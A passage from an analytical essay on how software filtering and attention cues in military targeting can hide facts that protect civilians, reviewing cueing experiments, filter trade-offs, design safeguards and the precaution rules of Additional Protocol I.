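Part of the explanation is that each trial ended once participants reported one object. With an arrow pointing to the tank, they found and reported it in a few seconds. Without an arrow, they scanned the hillside for longer and had more chances to come across the device. Real operators with a queue of nominations work in much the same way, moving on to the next item once the software has supplied a plausible answer.

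The mines allow a cleaner test of the arrow itself, because participants searched for the same object with and without it. The arrow made the search much faster but had no statistically reliable effect on how many mines people found, which was more than 90% either way. So on this task the cue bought time, and people paid for it with misses of something they weren't being guided to. (Tanks and soldiers also look different from each other, so the arrow may not account for the whole gap between 53% and 72%.)

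Yeh and colleagues also compared a display whose symbols stayed at fixed places on the screen with one whose symbols lined up with the landscape, so that the frame sat on the tank itself. People detected the device more often with the second design, by 17% according to the report, but the improvement was statistically clear only when the device stood near a soldier. The second design therefore didn't reliably undo the harm on the trials where the arrow had caused it.

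Yeh and Wickens then tested less reliable cues in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either every time or 75% of the time. Cues again helped people find the expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. More realistic images made people depend more on the cues, provided the cues were reliable.

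This result is a reason to doubt that better software will solve the problem. When the arrow is wrong a quarter of the time, people keep looking around. As it improves, they stop looking and become more likely to miss things it was never designed to find. Even a tank detector with perfect accuracy on tanks provides no information about clinics. Raising its accuracy could make the people using it better at finding tanks but worse at noticing that a building has become a hospital, and a test that counts only tanks would show only the improvement.

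Newer experiments have mostly had similar results. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and Rehberg, 2023) reports an experiment in which 56 people searched a scene through an augmented-reality headset whose cues were occasionally wrong. The cue that helped most when it was right also misled people most when it was wrong. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), a red circle usually marked the target. When it marked something else, people gave up the search sooner and missed more targets. A circle that was often wrong didn't have this effect, which fits the drone study.

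*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024) reports more mixed results. Players of a video game watched over a scene, as a soldier on overwatch would, and clicked on threats. Some players got cues to the frequent threats, but nobody got a cue to the rare one. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and cues produced only a general trend towards missing it, not the clear effect Nicoll had predicted. In the second, it appeared only once, and players with cues missed it more often than players without. Even cues that carried no information made players miss it more often, perhaps because they added clutter, though these cues had little effect when Nicoll repeated the experiment in virtual reality. Plausibly, people who have seen the rare threat a few times learn to watch for it. If so, cues are most likely to make operators miss the kinds of facts they have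 never encountered on the job.

### Dimming the less threatening aircraft

In contrast to these experiments, a study of Navy air defence suggests that software can usefully direct attention. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) gave 27 experienced US Navy users a realistic simulation in which they monitored crowded airspace and responded to serious threats. An algorithm continuously rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of those it rated low.

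Responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely on the dimmed display than on an ordinary one. The benefit was largest for threats towards the edges of the screen, where a busy operator looks least. Twenty-five of the 27 participants preferred the dimmed display. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats, so they responded faster without simply adopting the algorithm's assessment.

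The algorithm was a rule of thumb that sometimes rated aircraft wrongly. The Navy users distrusted its ratings and spot-checked the dimmed aircraft, which they could do because dimmed symbols stay on the screen. For the same reason, dimming, like highlighting, isn't filtering. If the algorithm had deleted the low-rated aircraft, the users would have had nothing to spot-check, and any aircraft it wrongly rated low would have been omitted from the display.

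It also helped that the algorithm scored aircraft by threat, because threatening aircraft were what the users were looking for. An experienced user could check a dimmed symbol's score against the aircraft's speed and heading. In the Illinois experiment, the arrow had no bearing on nuclear devices, so checking whether it was right about the tank could never have revealed one. Military displays that rank items by threat likewise rate what commanders are looking for when they ask what might attack them, but not when they ask who else is in a building. The Navy study by St John and colleagues measured only responses to threats, so its 25% figure doesn't show whether dimming makes people slower to notice civilians.

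Experience may also explain some of the difference. The Navy participants had used tactical displays in real operations and knew how such systems fail. Manson's targeter started out with similar doubts but lost them. A simulation of a few hours can't show whether the Navy users would still spot-check after six months in which the dimming was nearly always right.

### From the laboratory to combat

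The direction of the cueing effect probably carries over to military work. It has appeared with soldiers and civilians, and with still landscapes and simulated drone flights. Maven's yellow boxes around possible targets also closely resemble the arrow and frame in the Illinois experiment. In 1980 Edith Fischer, Richard Haines and Toni Price observed a similar effect in pilots, who were more likely to miss another aircraft straying onto the runway when a head-up display projected flight data onto their view ahead. Their study reported no significance tests, but a later analysis that pooled many such experiments confirmed the effect for very rare events.

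The 19-point gap between 53% and 72% comes from 16 people looking at still pictures. Its size doesn't carry over to combat, where there are reasons to expect both larger and smaller gaps.

Rarity would make things worse, because people search less thoroughly for things that are hardly ever there. Each participant in the Illinois experiment met the "unexpected" device about 40 times in two and a half hours, after a briefing on what it looked like. Few targeting officers see 40 misidentified clinics in a career. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images, without any cues, for an object that was present in half of them, a tenth of them or a hundredth of them. As the object became rarer, the share of objects missed rose from 7% to 16% to 30%.

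Danger to one's own side could also widen the gap. Laboratory participants lose nothing by looking a little longer, whereas the Uruzgan crew believed that American soldiers might die if they waited.

Working in teams should help, since several people may watch the same feed and a lawyer may review the target. In Uruzgan, the Florida screeners did see the children, but "child" became "adolescent" as the team relayed the report. The participants in these experiments worked alone, so the results measure what one person notices on one display, not how well a headquarters passes on what somebody noticed.

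The experimental tasks differ even more from the operator's task at the depot in the previous section. The scout in the Illinois experiment could recognise a nuclear device on sight, whereas the operator has to infer the clinic from several weak signals. None of these cueing experiments had people combine scattered clues while software directed their attention to something else, and none used a language model that summarises the evidence and answers questions. The studies that recruited military users date from 1998, 2001 and 2005, when the automation drew arrows or dimmed symbols. Inference takes more time and attention than recognition, so people hurrying from one nomination to the next would probably do worse at it, but this is a guess based on the simpler task.

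In one respect, the experiments also made detection easier than it would be if software had removed the information. Participants missed the nuclear device nearly half the time, but they could have found it by turning their heads, and the Navy users could inspect any aircraft the algorithm had dimmed. Looking harder at the display won't reveal facts that software has removed. For those facts, the 53% detection rate is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, unless the operator has another source and a reason to check it.

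## The design choice between overload and omission

Designers can reduce omission by letting more items through the filter, but every extra item adds to overload, and even a small reduction in omission can require many extra items.

Suppose N items arrive in a day, and a share p of them are legally relevant, meaning that they bear on whether an attack is lawful. The filter lets through a share r of the relevant items (its recall) and a share f of the irrelevant ones (its false-show rate). The display then holds N[pr + (1 − p)f] items, and the filter drops Np(1 − r) relevant ones. Take N = 20,000 and p = 0.1%, so that 20 items are relevant, and compare a strict filter with a loose one:

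| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (r) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| False-show rate (f) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Items on the display | 218 | 2,018 |
| Relevant items dropped | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share of displayed relevant items that the operator notices | 95% | 50% |
| Relevant items noticed | about 17 | about 10 |

The loose filter drops a tenth as many relevant items as the strict one, but it also shows about 2,000 irrelevant items to an operator, who then overlooks half of the relevant ones. Someone who tested only the software would therefore choose the loose filter, even though the strict one would do better in a test that included the operator.

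### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The two formulas follow from the definitions, but every number put into them is an assumption. The noticing rates matter most. If the operator notices 95% on the short list, the loose filter does better only if they also notice more than 86% on the long one. That seems unlikely in an ordinary shift, because at ten seconds an item the short list takes 36 minutes to read and the long one five and a half hours.

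The experiments on rare targets allow a rough check. About one item in 12 is relevant on the strict filter's short list, and about one in 100 on the loose filter's long list. At similar frequencies, the people Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested missed 16% and 30% of the targets, respectively. At those miss rates, the operator would notice about 15 relevant items with the strict filter and 14 with the loose one. The strict filter is probably still better, but perhaps by much less than in the table.

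The strict filter's advantage over the loose one grows when facts matter only in combination, like the four weak signals that there is a clinic at the depot. If the signals are independent, the chance that all four get through the filter and the operator notices them all is 53% with the strict filter and 6% with the loose one.

Adding readers would favour the loose filter, because an item one person overlooks is still on the list for another to find. If three people read the long list and each independently notices half of the relevant items, they find about 17 between them, the same as one person with the short list. With the strict filter, no number of readers can find more than 18. A headquarters with many analysts can therefore use a looser filter than one with a single tired officer. But real readers aren't independent, because people who share an expectation, as the Uruzgan crew did,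 tend to overlook the same things.

### What each error costs, and who decides

The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Moving from the strict filter to the loose one adds 1.8 relevant items and about 1,800 irrelevant ones, or about 1,000 irrelevant items for each relevant one. At ten seconds per item, finding each additional relevant item takes nearly three hours of reading. Most people would spend three hours to avoid bombing a school, but doing so leaves less time to check other targets.

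A designer who knew how much harm each error does could calculate the threshold. Let k be the harm from dropping a relevant item divided by the harm from showing an irrelevant one. The filter should then show any item whose probability of being relevant is above 1/(1 + k), which is about 1% if k is 100 and about 0.1% if k is 1,000.

Any threshold therefore implies a value of k, even if nobody chose it deliberately. A default of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad. The depot's classifier kept only labels that scored above 0.6. If its scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold implies that a false stretcher label is one and a half times as bad as a missed stretcher, a weighting that a commander would be unlikely to choose on purpose.

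People disagree about the harms of overload and omission, and not for technical reasons. David Deptula, a retired US general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, gives one view in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* He recalls that restrictive rules made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. He also says planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some strikes required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. On this view, a needless warning can do great harm by delaying or preventing a strike.

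Governments and senior commanders set the relative weight of overload and omission through rules of engagement, approval levels and limits on civilian deaths. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Israel's military reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. The military maintains that its decisions comply with the law. A report that a family of four lives next door to a target could stop a strike under the lower limit but perhaps not under the higher one. A ranker trained on decisions made under the higher limit would learn to rank such reports lower, even if nobody changed its threshold.

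US policy has also moved towards accepting more risk to civilians. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration lowered the approval level for lethal force, broadened the categories of targets, and in 2025 ended a programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians are. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official who called Maven a "better layer of protection" for people in areas under attack. But somebody still has to decide how heavily the software should penalise leaving out a clinic, and the staff the Pentagon dismissed were the people most likely to argue for a heavy penalty.

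Within those policies, a contractor's engineer or whoever configures the display often chooses the setting. Commanders already approve a written list of the information they must have, and they could approve a value of k in the same way, at least for facts about protected sites.

### Why a filter that finds enemies can miss clinics

A filter can have an overall recall of 0.90 and still miss every fact that protects civilians. Suppose that 18 of the 20 relevant items concern enemy forces and two concern a clinic. A filter that passes the 18 and drops the two about the clinic has a recall of 0.90. A test that reports only overall recall would give it the same score as a filter that drops two facts about enemy trucks.

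A threat filter is likely to omit evidence of civilian use, because that evidence often counts against the threat it is built to detect. An ambulance lowers the probability that a site is a missile battery, so the filter ranks the site lower or leaves the ambulance out. An empty site and a site with patients can both get low threat scores, so the filter hides both.

Human analysts have a similar bias. Before a planned attack, they study the routine movements of people and vehicles around a site, known as its "pattern of life". *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), by the research organisation CNA, finds that these assessments tend to include threat locations but not civilian or humanitarian ones. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military mistook an aid worker's car for a suicide bomber's. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's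 premises earlier that day. The military treated visits to suspected threat locations as evidence, but CNA notes that it had no equivalent process for visits that suggest someone is harmless.

Sensors and procedures can further lower recall for protective facts. A red cross on a roof may not stand out to a pilot looking through an infrared camera. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, so they can't see anyone walking towards the target. Forces in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding. Estimates of civilian harm also describe a single moment, and CNA found no standard process for checking whether anything had changed between the estimate and the strike.

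These gaps seem to account for a lot of the harm. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. In the vast majority, people had missed signs that civilians were present or had mistaken civilians for combatants, while in a minority the military had knowingly accepted harm to civilians.

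Better target recognition wouldn't solve this problem, because a system can correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss a reason not to attack. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes this point and argues that people are very good at spotting such reasons, or can learn to be. That is plausible, but only when the system shows them the relevant information.

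### Dimming and exempting data

The trade-off in the table assumes a single filter with a single threshold, which either displays or omits each item. Designers can relax these assumptions in several ways.

**Dimming** leaves low-ranked items on the screen, so users can spot-check them, as users did in the Navy experiment by St John and colleagues. It has few drawbacks when everything fits on one map, but it doesn't shorten a long list. Under the strict filter, 19,782 grey items would sit below the 218 bright ones. An operator who opened 200 grey items at random would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the two relevant ones. On a map, the operator can do better by checking only the grey symbols near the target.

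Exempting certain classes of data from filtering is a stronger safeguard. A headquarters could require the software to display every no-strike entry near a target, every message from an aid organisation, and every sighting of a child or a protective symbol. Recall for those classes is then 100% at that filtering step, whatever threshold applies to other data.

The rule works only if the data carries the right label. It would have saved the charity's coordinates at the depot, but not the 31 ambulance visits that the traffic camera recorded as trucks. Exempt classes also add bulk. If they bring in 500 items a day, the strict filter's list more than triples, and other offices will want exemptions for their own data. Adversaries may also paint red crosses on buildings that aren't entitled to them, but that is a poor reason to filter the symbols out, because an operator can't judge a doubtful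 red cross without seeing it.

The same rule should apply to fast strikes. Devitt and colleagues describe the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and Saudi-led attacks on hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals were on the no-strike list, had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent. Most of the attacks in Yemen used dynamic targeting, which may move too fast for the usual checks against the list.

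### A separate search for reasons not to strike

A second search improves the trade-off between overload and omission more than any other option. Once someone has nominated a target, software can search only the data about its surroundings for facts that would disqualify the target. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 items concern the area around one target, and two of those are protective. Even the loose filter, with its recall of 0.99, would then show only about 22 items. A loose threshold is practical here because the pool is small and a larger share of it is relevant.

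At an AI expo in Washington in 2025, Palantir engineers demonstrated a tool called the Collateral Concern Check. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it searches within a set distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians might gather. The search always includes the global no-strike list, but users choose any other data sets, the radius, and how many times the check runs during the targeting process.

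Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone-location data, recent photos and videos from social media, and material from aid groups. Much of this comes as PDFs, images and posts that nobody has time to review by hand. A related product, Target Workbench, has optional AI that scans such sources for signs of civilians, including those there only temporarily. An operator confirms or rejects each detection, and the confirmed ones can then be used in the collateral check.

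At the depot, a check with a radius of 100 metres would have caught the charity's record 40 metres away, provided that the system ran the check before merging that record into the military one. The check would also have found the letter about twenty beds if someone had connected the liaison office's mailbox. The tool's settings therefore do part of the filtering. With a small radius or a missing data set, the tool can report "no concerns found", and the screen looks the same whether there are no civilians nearby or nobody searched the source that mentions them. A better display would list the sources searched and their dates beside that message.

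A search that returns 22 items is manageable for one target, but 1,000 targets a day would bring 22,000 items. Deptula expects thousands of targets a day in a war with China and thinks these tools wouldn't apply there, because few civilians would be near an invasion fleet or a buried command post. A Pentagon official told the magazine that greater speed puts civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could divert weapons onto them. Deptula is probably right about the fleet, but his argument is weaker for ports, railways and power stations, where civilians work.

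Other proposals give the second search more to look for. CNA suggests software that would:

- alert operators when people or vehicles enter the area around a target;
- compare the images behind the estimate of civilian harm with newer ones, and flag details such as extra vehicles beside a building;
- recognise protective symbols, which Australia's military has tried in field experiments;
- warn that the vehicle a drone is following may no longer be the one it started with.

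CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* concludes that AI could at least partly reduce all 12 pathways to civilian harm that its analysts identified. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) cites a training exercise in which a team used social media to discover a planned ambush, and proposes the same kind of analysis for risks to civilians. Analysts could use much the same posts and software for both purposes and change only the question. After the school strike in Iran, Palantir built tools that re-check intelligence for disqualifying facts, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

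There is little evidence yet that these systems save lives. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no support for the claim that Maven's AI targeting has reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. Maven does much more than search for civilians, so this finding doesn't show that a tool dedicated to that search would fail, but the makers of such a tool still have to show that it works.

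### Better no-strike data

A second search can find only what someone has recorded. In Syria, aid organisations e-mail a form with their locations to the UN's humanitarian coordination office, which forwards it to the warring parties without checking it. The forms can contain errors, which gives armed forces a reason to disregard them. *Artificial intelligence and humanitarian obligations* (Trusilo and Danks, 2023) proposes connecting aid organisations directly to military intelligence systems. The software would verify who sent a location and compare the location with satellite images, geotagged photos, intercepted calls and written reports. It would also confirm receipt, so that a hospital would know whether its entry had arrived.

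Devitt and colleagues propose a shared network in which a blockchain records each message, and no party can alter the record without detection. After an attack on a hospital, investigators could then establish who had sent the hospital's location and when.

Trusilo and Danks acknowledge serious objections. Some armed groups attack aid workers deliberately, so a database of the workers' locations would endanger them if it leaked. Armed forces may fear that an outside connection would let an adversary break in or feed false locations into the system.

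Automatic checking adds another filter, which can miss true entries. A clinic that opened two weeks ago in a former ammunition hall would have few photos online and still look like a warehouse from above, so the software would struggle to confirm it. It would be safer to display unconfirmed entries with a label than to withhold them until the software finds a match.

### Sources, dates and hidden items

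**Links to raw sources** let an operator recover details that a summary lost. Someone who reads "truck traffic has risen" could open the camera footage and see that the trucks are ambulances. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross goes further and recommends that users be able to check a system's output against another source of information. A link to the satellite image behind a detection helps an operator catch a misreading of that image, but not a change that happened after the satellite passed. Checking links also takes time. At a minute each, 218 items would take more than three and a half hours, and the operator would still not see items that the filter dropped, because they have no links.

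The age of data is easy to display and often important. An operator who sees that an image is eight years old has a reason to ask for a new one. But old records are common, and most old records of buildings are still correct, so people learn to ignore the warning. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays CNN's report that target records in the Iran war carried warnings that they were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who didn't compare old and new satellite photos would have had little reason to doubt the target. Software could place the two images side by side whenever a record passes a certain age, since a visible change is harder to dismiss than a date.

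**Displayed confidence** shows the operator where the software needs help. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) presents schematic designs for a submarine's periscope display. When the software can't classify a vessel as military or civilian, a warning appears across the main screen. Coloured overlays then show which parts of the image influenced each label, and in one example they show that a harpoon shifted the classification towards "military". This helps when the uncertainty is between labels available to the software, but it wouldn't have helped at the depot, where "ammunition storage" had a high confidence rating because it had been correct two weeks earlier.

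**Showing what the filter left out** is the most direct answer to omission, since it at least makes the gap visible. A bare total does little, because "19,782 items hidden" would appear every day. Counts by place and source are more useful. If the display showed three hidden items from humanitarian sources for Hall 3 and none for the other halls, an operator would have a reason to open them. These counts take up space, depend on the software attaching each item to the right building, and can't include facts that never entered the system. But reading them takes only a few seconds per target, far less than reading a list of 2,000 items.

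### Forced pauses

All of these designs assume that someone has time to look. Soldiers use the term "tactical patience" for waiting, when they safely can, to learn more. In one example from CNA, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. Software could enforce a similar delay by blocking approval until someone has checked a particular fact. Palantir's *Target Workbench* already lets users require extra approvals for sensitive targets, and it logs changes.

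A pause can let a real target escape and can be deadly for troops under fire, so any rule requiring one needs an exception for self-defence. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* objects both to decisions made in seconds and to recommendations whose underlying data nobody can inspect. The two problems need solving together, because a pause does little good unless the operator can use it to check another source.

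Pausing five minutes for each of 5,000 targets a day would take about 417 hours of work, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts. If the software paused only the 5% of targets with a possible civilian concern, three people could do the checking. But selective pausing depends on the filter's recall for protective facts. The depot had no flag, so it would have gone through without a pause. A headquarters could reduce that risk by also pausing a random sample of unflagged targets and having someone search the unfiltered data on each.

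## What information the law requires before and during an attack

Anyone who searches the unfiltered data on a target has to know what to look for. Most of this information follows from Article 57 of AP I, in full the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977). The treaty doesn't list the information, but it can be inferred from each duty the treaty sets out, because nobody can carry out the duties without certain facts.

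### From the rules to the facts

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks meets the first condition by its nature and a mountain pass may meet it by its location, but a school can meet it only through what fighters do or intend to do there. The staff therefore need evidence, with dates, of what is happening in the building now. They also need to know what the strike would gain, and sensors cannot detect this because it depends on the commander's own plan.

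Quéguiner (2006) concludes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that attackers must collect information about the target's immediate surroundings as well as the target itself, and must update it if time passes between the decision and the attack. Attackers have little time to do this when a target appears suddenly. Quéguiner cites a Human Rights Watch report on the 2003 Iraq war, which found that US estimates of civilian harm usually worked fairly well for planned strikes but not for sudden ones.

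Two further rules depend on those details about the surroundings. Article 57(2)(a)(iii), the rule of proportionality, forbids excessive civilian harm. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, even when the harm wouldn't be excessive. Suppose planners expect a strike to kill two civilians, and the software raises an alarm only above five. Both civilians leave the building at 5 p.m., but this doesn't affect the alarm, so a filter built around the alarm could drop that fact. If the attackers can wait until 6 p.m., however, they can use that fact to save both lives, and the law requires them to do so.

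Article 57(2)(b) imposes a duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, for example because the target has special protection or the expected civilian harm is excessive. Unlike the earlier rules, it doesn't name the people it binds, so on its face it also covers a pilot or drone operator. A filter that supports this rule has to keep monitoring a target after the commander has approved it and alert someone who can still stop the strike. A display that lists only pending decisions would not do this, because approved targets would drop off the list.

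Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. To judge whether a warning is effective, the staff need to know how to reach the people at risk, where those people could go, and whether they went.

Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. People qualify if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or can't defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule covers anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. The evidence may last only seconds, and a detector whose only labels are "person" and "weapon" will give the same output for a fighter aiming a rifle and one laying it down.

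Hospitals, certain cultural sites, dams and nuclear power stations have special protection. A civilian medical unit qualifies under Article 12 if, for example, it belongs to a party to the conflict or has that party's official recognition and authorisation. A lawyer reviewing a charity's clinic may therefore need paperwork as well as camera footage. Without the paperwork, the clinic would normally still be a civilian object. Under Article 13, a medical unit loses its protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function. Even then, it keeps its protection until attackers have given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning has gone unheeded.

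Article 13 also lists things that do not count as harmful acts:

- staff who carry light weapons to defend themselves or their patients;
- sentries or an escort;
- small arms taken from the wounded and not yet handed in;
- soldiers who are there for medical reasons.

A threat filter would probably rank all of these highly. A report of "armed men at the hospital" would tend to reach a commander, but the reason they are armed, which decides the legal question, is more easily lost.

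| Rule in AP I | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 52(2) and 57(2)(a)(i) | Is the target a military objective now? | Current use, with dates; contribution to the enemy's operations; expected gain from the strike |
| Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Would another weapon, angle or hour harm fewer civilians? | Who is nearby at each hour; how the buildings are constructed; which weapons are available and what they do |
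| Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Likely deaths, injuries and damage; the advantage the commander expects |
| Article 57(3) | Would a different target bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians? | The same facts about the alternative targets |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Has anything changed since approval? | Live observation of the target and its surroundings; new reports; a working link to someone who can stop the attack |
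| Article 57(2)(c) | Can the attackers warn civilians, and did the warning work? | Ways to reach people; safe routes; whether people left; the military cost of losing surprise |
| Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | Is there doubt about whether the person or object is civilian? | Conflicting reports; confidence levels; sources that nobody has checked |
| Article 41 | Has this person surrendered or become helpless? | Gestures, dropped weapons, injuries, hostile acts, attempts to escape |
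| Articles 12 and 13 | Is this a protected medical unit, and has it lost its protection? | Medical use; official authorisation; who is armed and why; any warning and the response |

### Countries outside the treaty, and the dispute over doubt

Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to AP I, but customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law, still binds both. Most of the rules in the table have a basis in custom or in older treaties. Quéguiner notes that the duty to warn civilians goes back to the earliest treaties on the law of war, and the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which both countries have ratified, protect hospitals. Wolf writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) that the duty to verify targets probably also applies to every country, in wars between states and in civil wars.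 The Red Cross's commentary on AP I called that duty new, but Quéguiner argues that the treaty only wrote down existing law. The US now accepts the duty. In the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced a new section of the manual on feasible precautions to verify targets.

States disagree more about doubt. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as schools, houses and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such a place is helping the enemy's military action, attackers must presume that it is not. (This may not help a new clinic in a former ammunition hall, because the hall's normal purpose was military.)

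Until 2023, the Pentagon's manual denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. It warned that a presumption could demand more certainty than war allows and could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The current version requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Being a man of military age, for example, isn't enough to make someone a target. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, welcomed the change as a correction that matches what US forces already did. He adds that the US had accepted wording identical to Article 52(3) in a treaty on mines, but that the Pentagon had expressed concern about some readings of Article 50(1). He also thinks that no serious commentator believes customary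 law presumes civilian status whenever there is any doubt at all.

This leaves the required level of certainty open. A former legal adviser to US commanders objects in *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that a lawyer can't usefully tell a commander to presume civilian status without saying how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of "certain enough", partly because armed forces don't choose targets that way. If they are right, the law doesn't give engineers a single confidence score above which a target is lawful.

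### Writing "legally relevant" into a specification

An engineer can exempt labelled data, such as no-strike entries, from filtering, but this will not ensure that the filter shows every legally relevant fact, because the law also protects places that have no label. For example, Article 12(3) of Additional Protocol I invites the parties to notify each other of their medical units' locations, but a hospital keeps its protection even if the other side was never notified of its location.

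Most of the data in the table has no label, because its relevance depends on what else the staff know. One could define an item as legally relevant, given a set of other items, if adding it could change whether the attack is lawful or how the attackers must carry it out. For example, an ambulance at a depot may mean very little on its own but be decisive once the staff also know about the charity's letter and the new ramp. Software that scores each item separately can't represent this dependence, however accurate its scores are.

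Checking every combination of items in a whole day's data isn't practical, because 20,000 items form about 200 million pairs and nearly 7 quadrillion groups of four. The 200 items about one target's surroundings form 19,900 pairs and about 65 million groups of four. A computer could score these if someone could define what a worrying group looks like. A language model could instead read the 200 items together, without listing the combinations, but the medical tests suggest that it would miss some of the important combinations.

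The specification also has to preserve doubt. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, quotes the Red Cross's 1987 commentary, under which decision-makers should call for more information even if their doubt is slight. Doubt usually comes from weak or conflicting reports, which a filter removes when it discards low-confidence labels or merges two records and keeps the more trusted value. The result looks more certain than the underlying evidence, so the commander has no reason to ask for more information.

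Specifying questions may work better than specifying items of information. Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, lists questions that intelligence should answer before a lawful strike: what the target is and what it gives the enemy, what destroying it would be worth, where it is and whether it moves, how analysts identified it, what would happen to civilians, and how certain the analyst is and why. Software could be required to answer each question with sources and dates or display "unknown". For many buildings, some answers would be "unknown" because, as Voss notes, a satellite image can't show what is inside and an intercepted call reveals only what the speaker believes. But "unknown" will appear often, and operators may learn to ignore it as they ignore warnings about old data.

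Engineers have little public guidance to work from. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it. The new text includes more on reducing civilian harm and envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

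### Where a lost fact does its damage

Wolf divides target verification into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at each one. A careful legal decision about a factory does not protect civilians if the pilots, flying high for safety, bomb a civilian factory that looks similar.

Wolf illustrates the stages with two Israeli systems that *+972 Magazine* described in April 2024, but cautions that the facts are disputed. According to that report, a system called Lavender analysed data on most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, and an operator reportedly checked only that the person was male. A second system, Where's Daddy?, then alerted operators when someone on the target list reached home,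 and an attack followed.

The Israeli military denied this account in a statement published by the Guardian that month. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own directives, and that its procedures require an assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm for each target.

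The two accounts differ most on how much people check. Even if the military's account is right, a database that combines intelligence into a summary for an analyst can filter out facts, and the analyst's independent examination can recover them only if it goes beyond the summary.

The first stage in Wolf's scheme is **legal qualification**, in which people decide which individuals, objects or classes of them are lawful targets. Wolf thinks people probably made this decision about Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives without Lavender. According to the ICRC, forces in a war against an armed group may target its fighters, but may target civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If a group's membership records mix fighters with payroll clerks and the lawyers don't know this, they could wrongly classify every listed member as a lawful target. Every later stage could then work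 perfectly and still select clerks.

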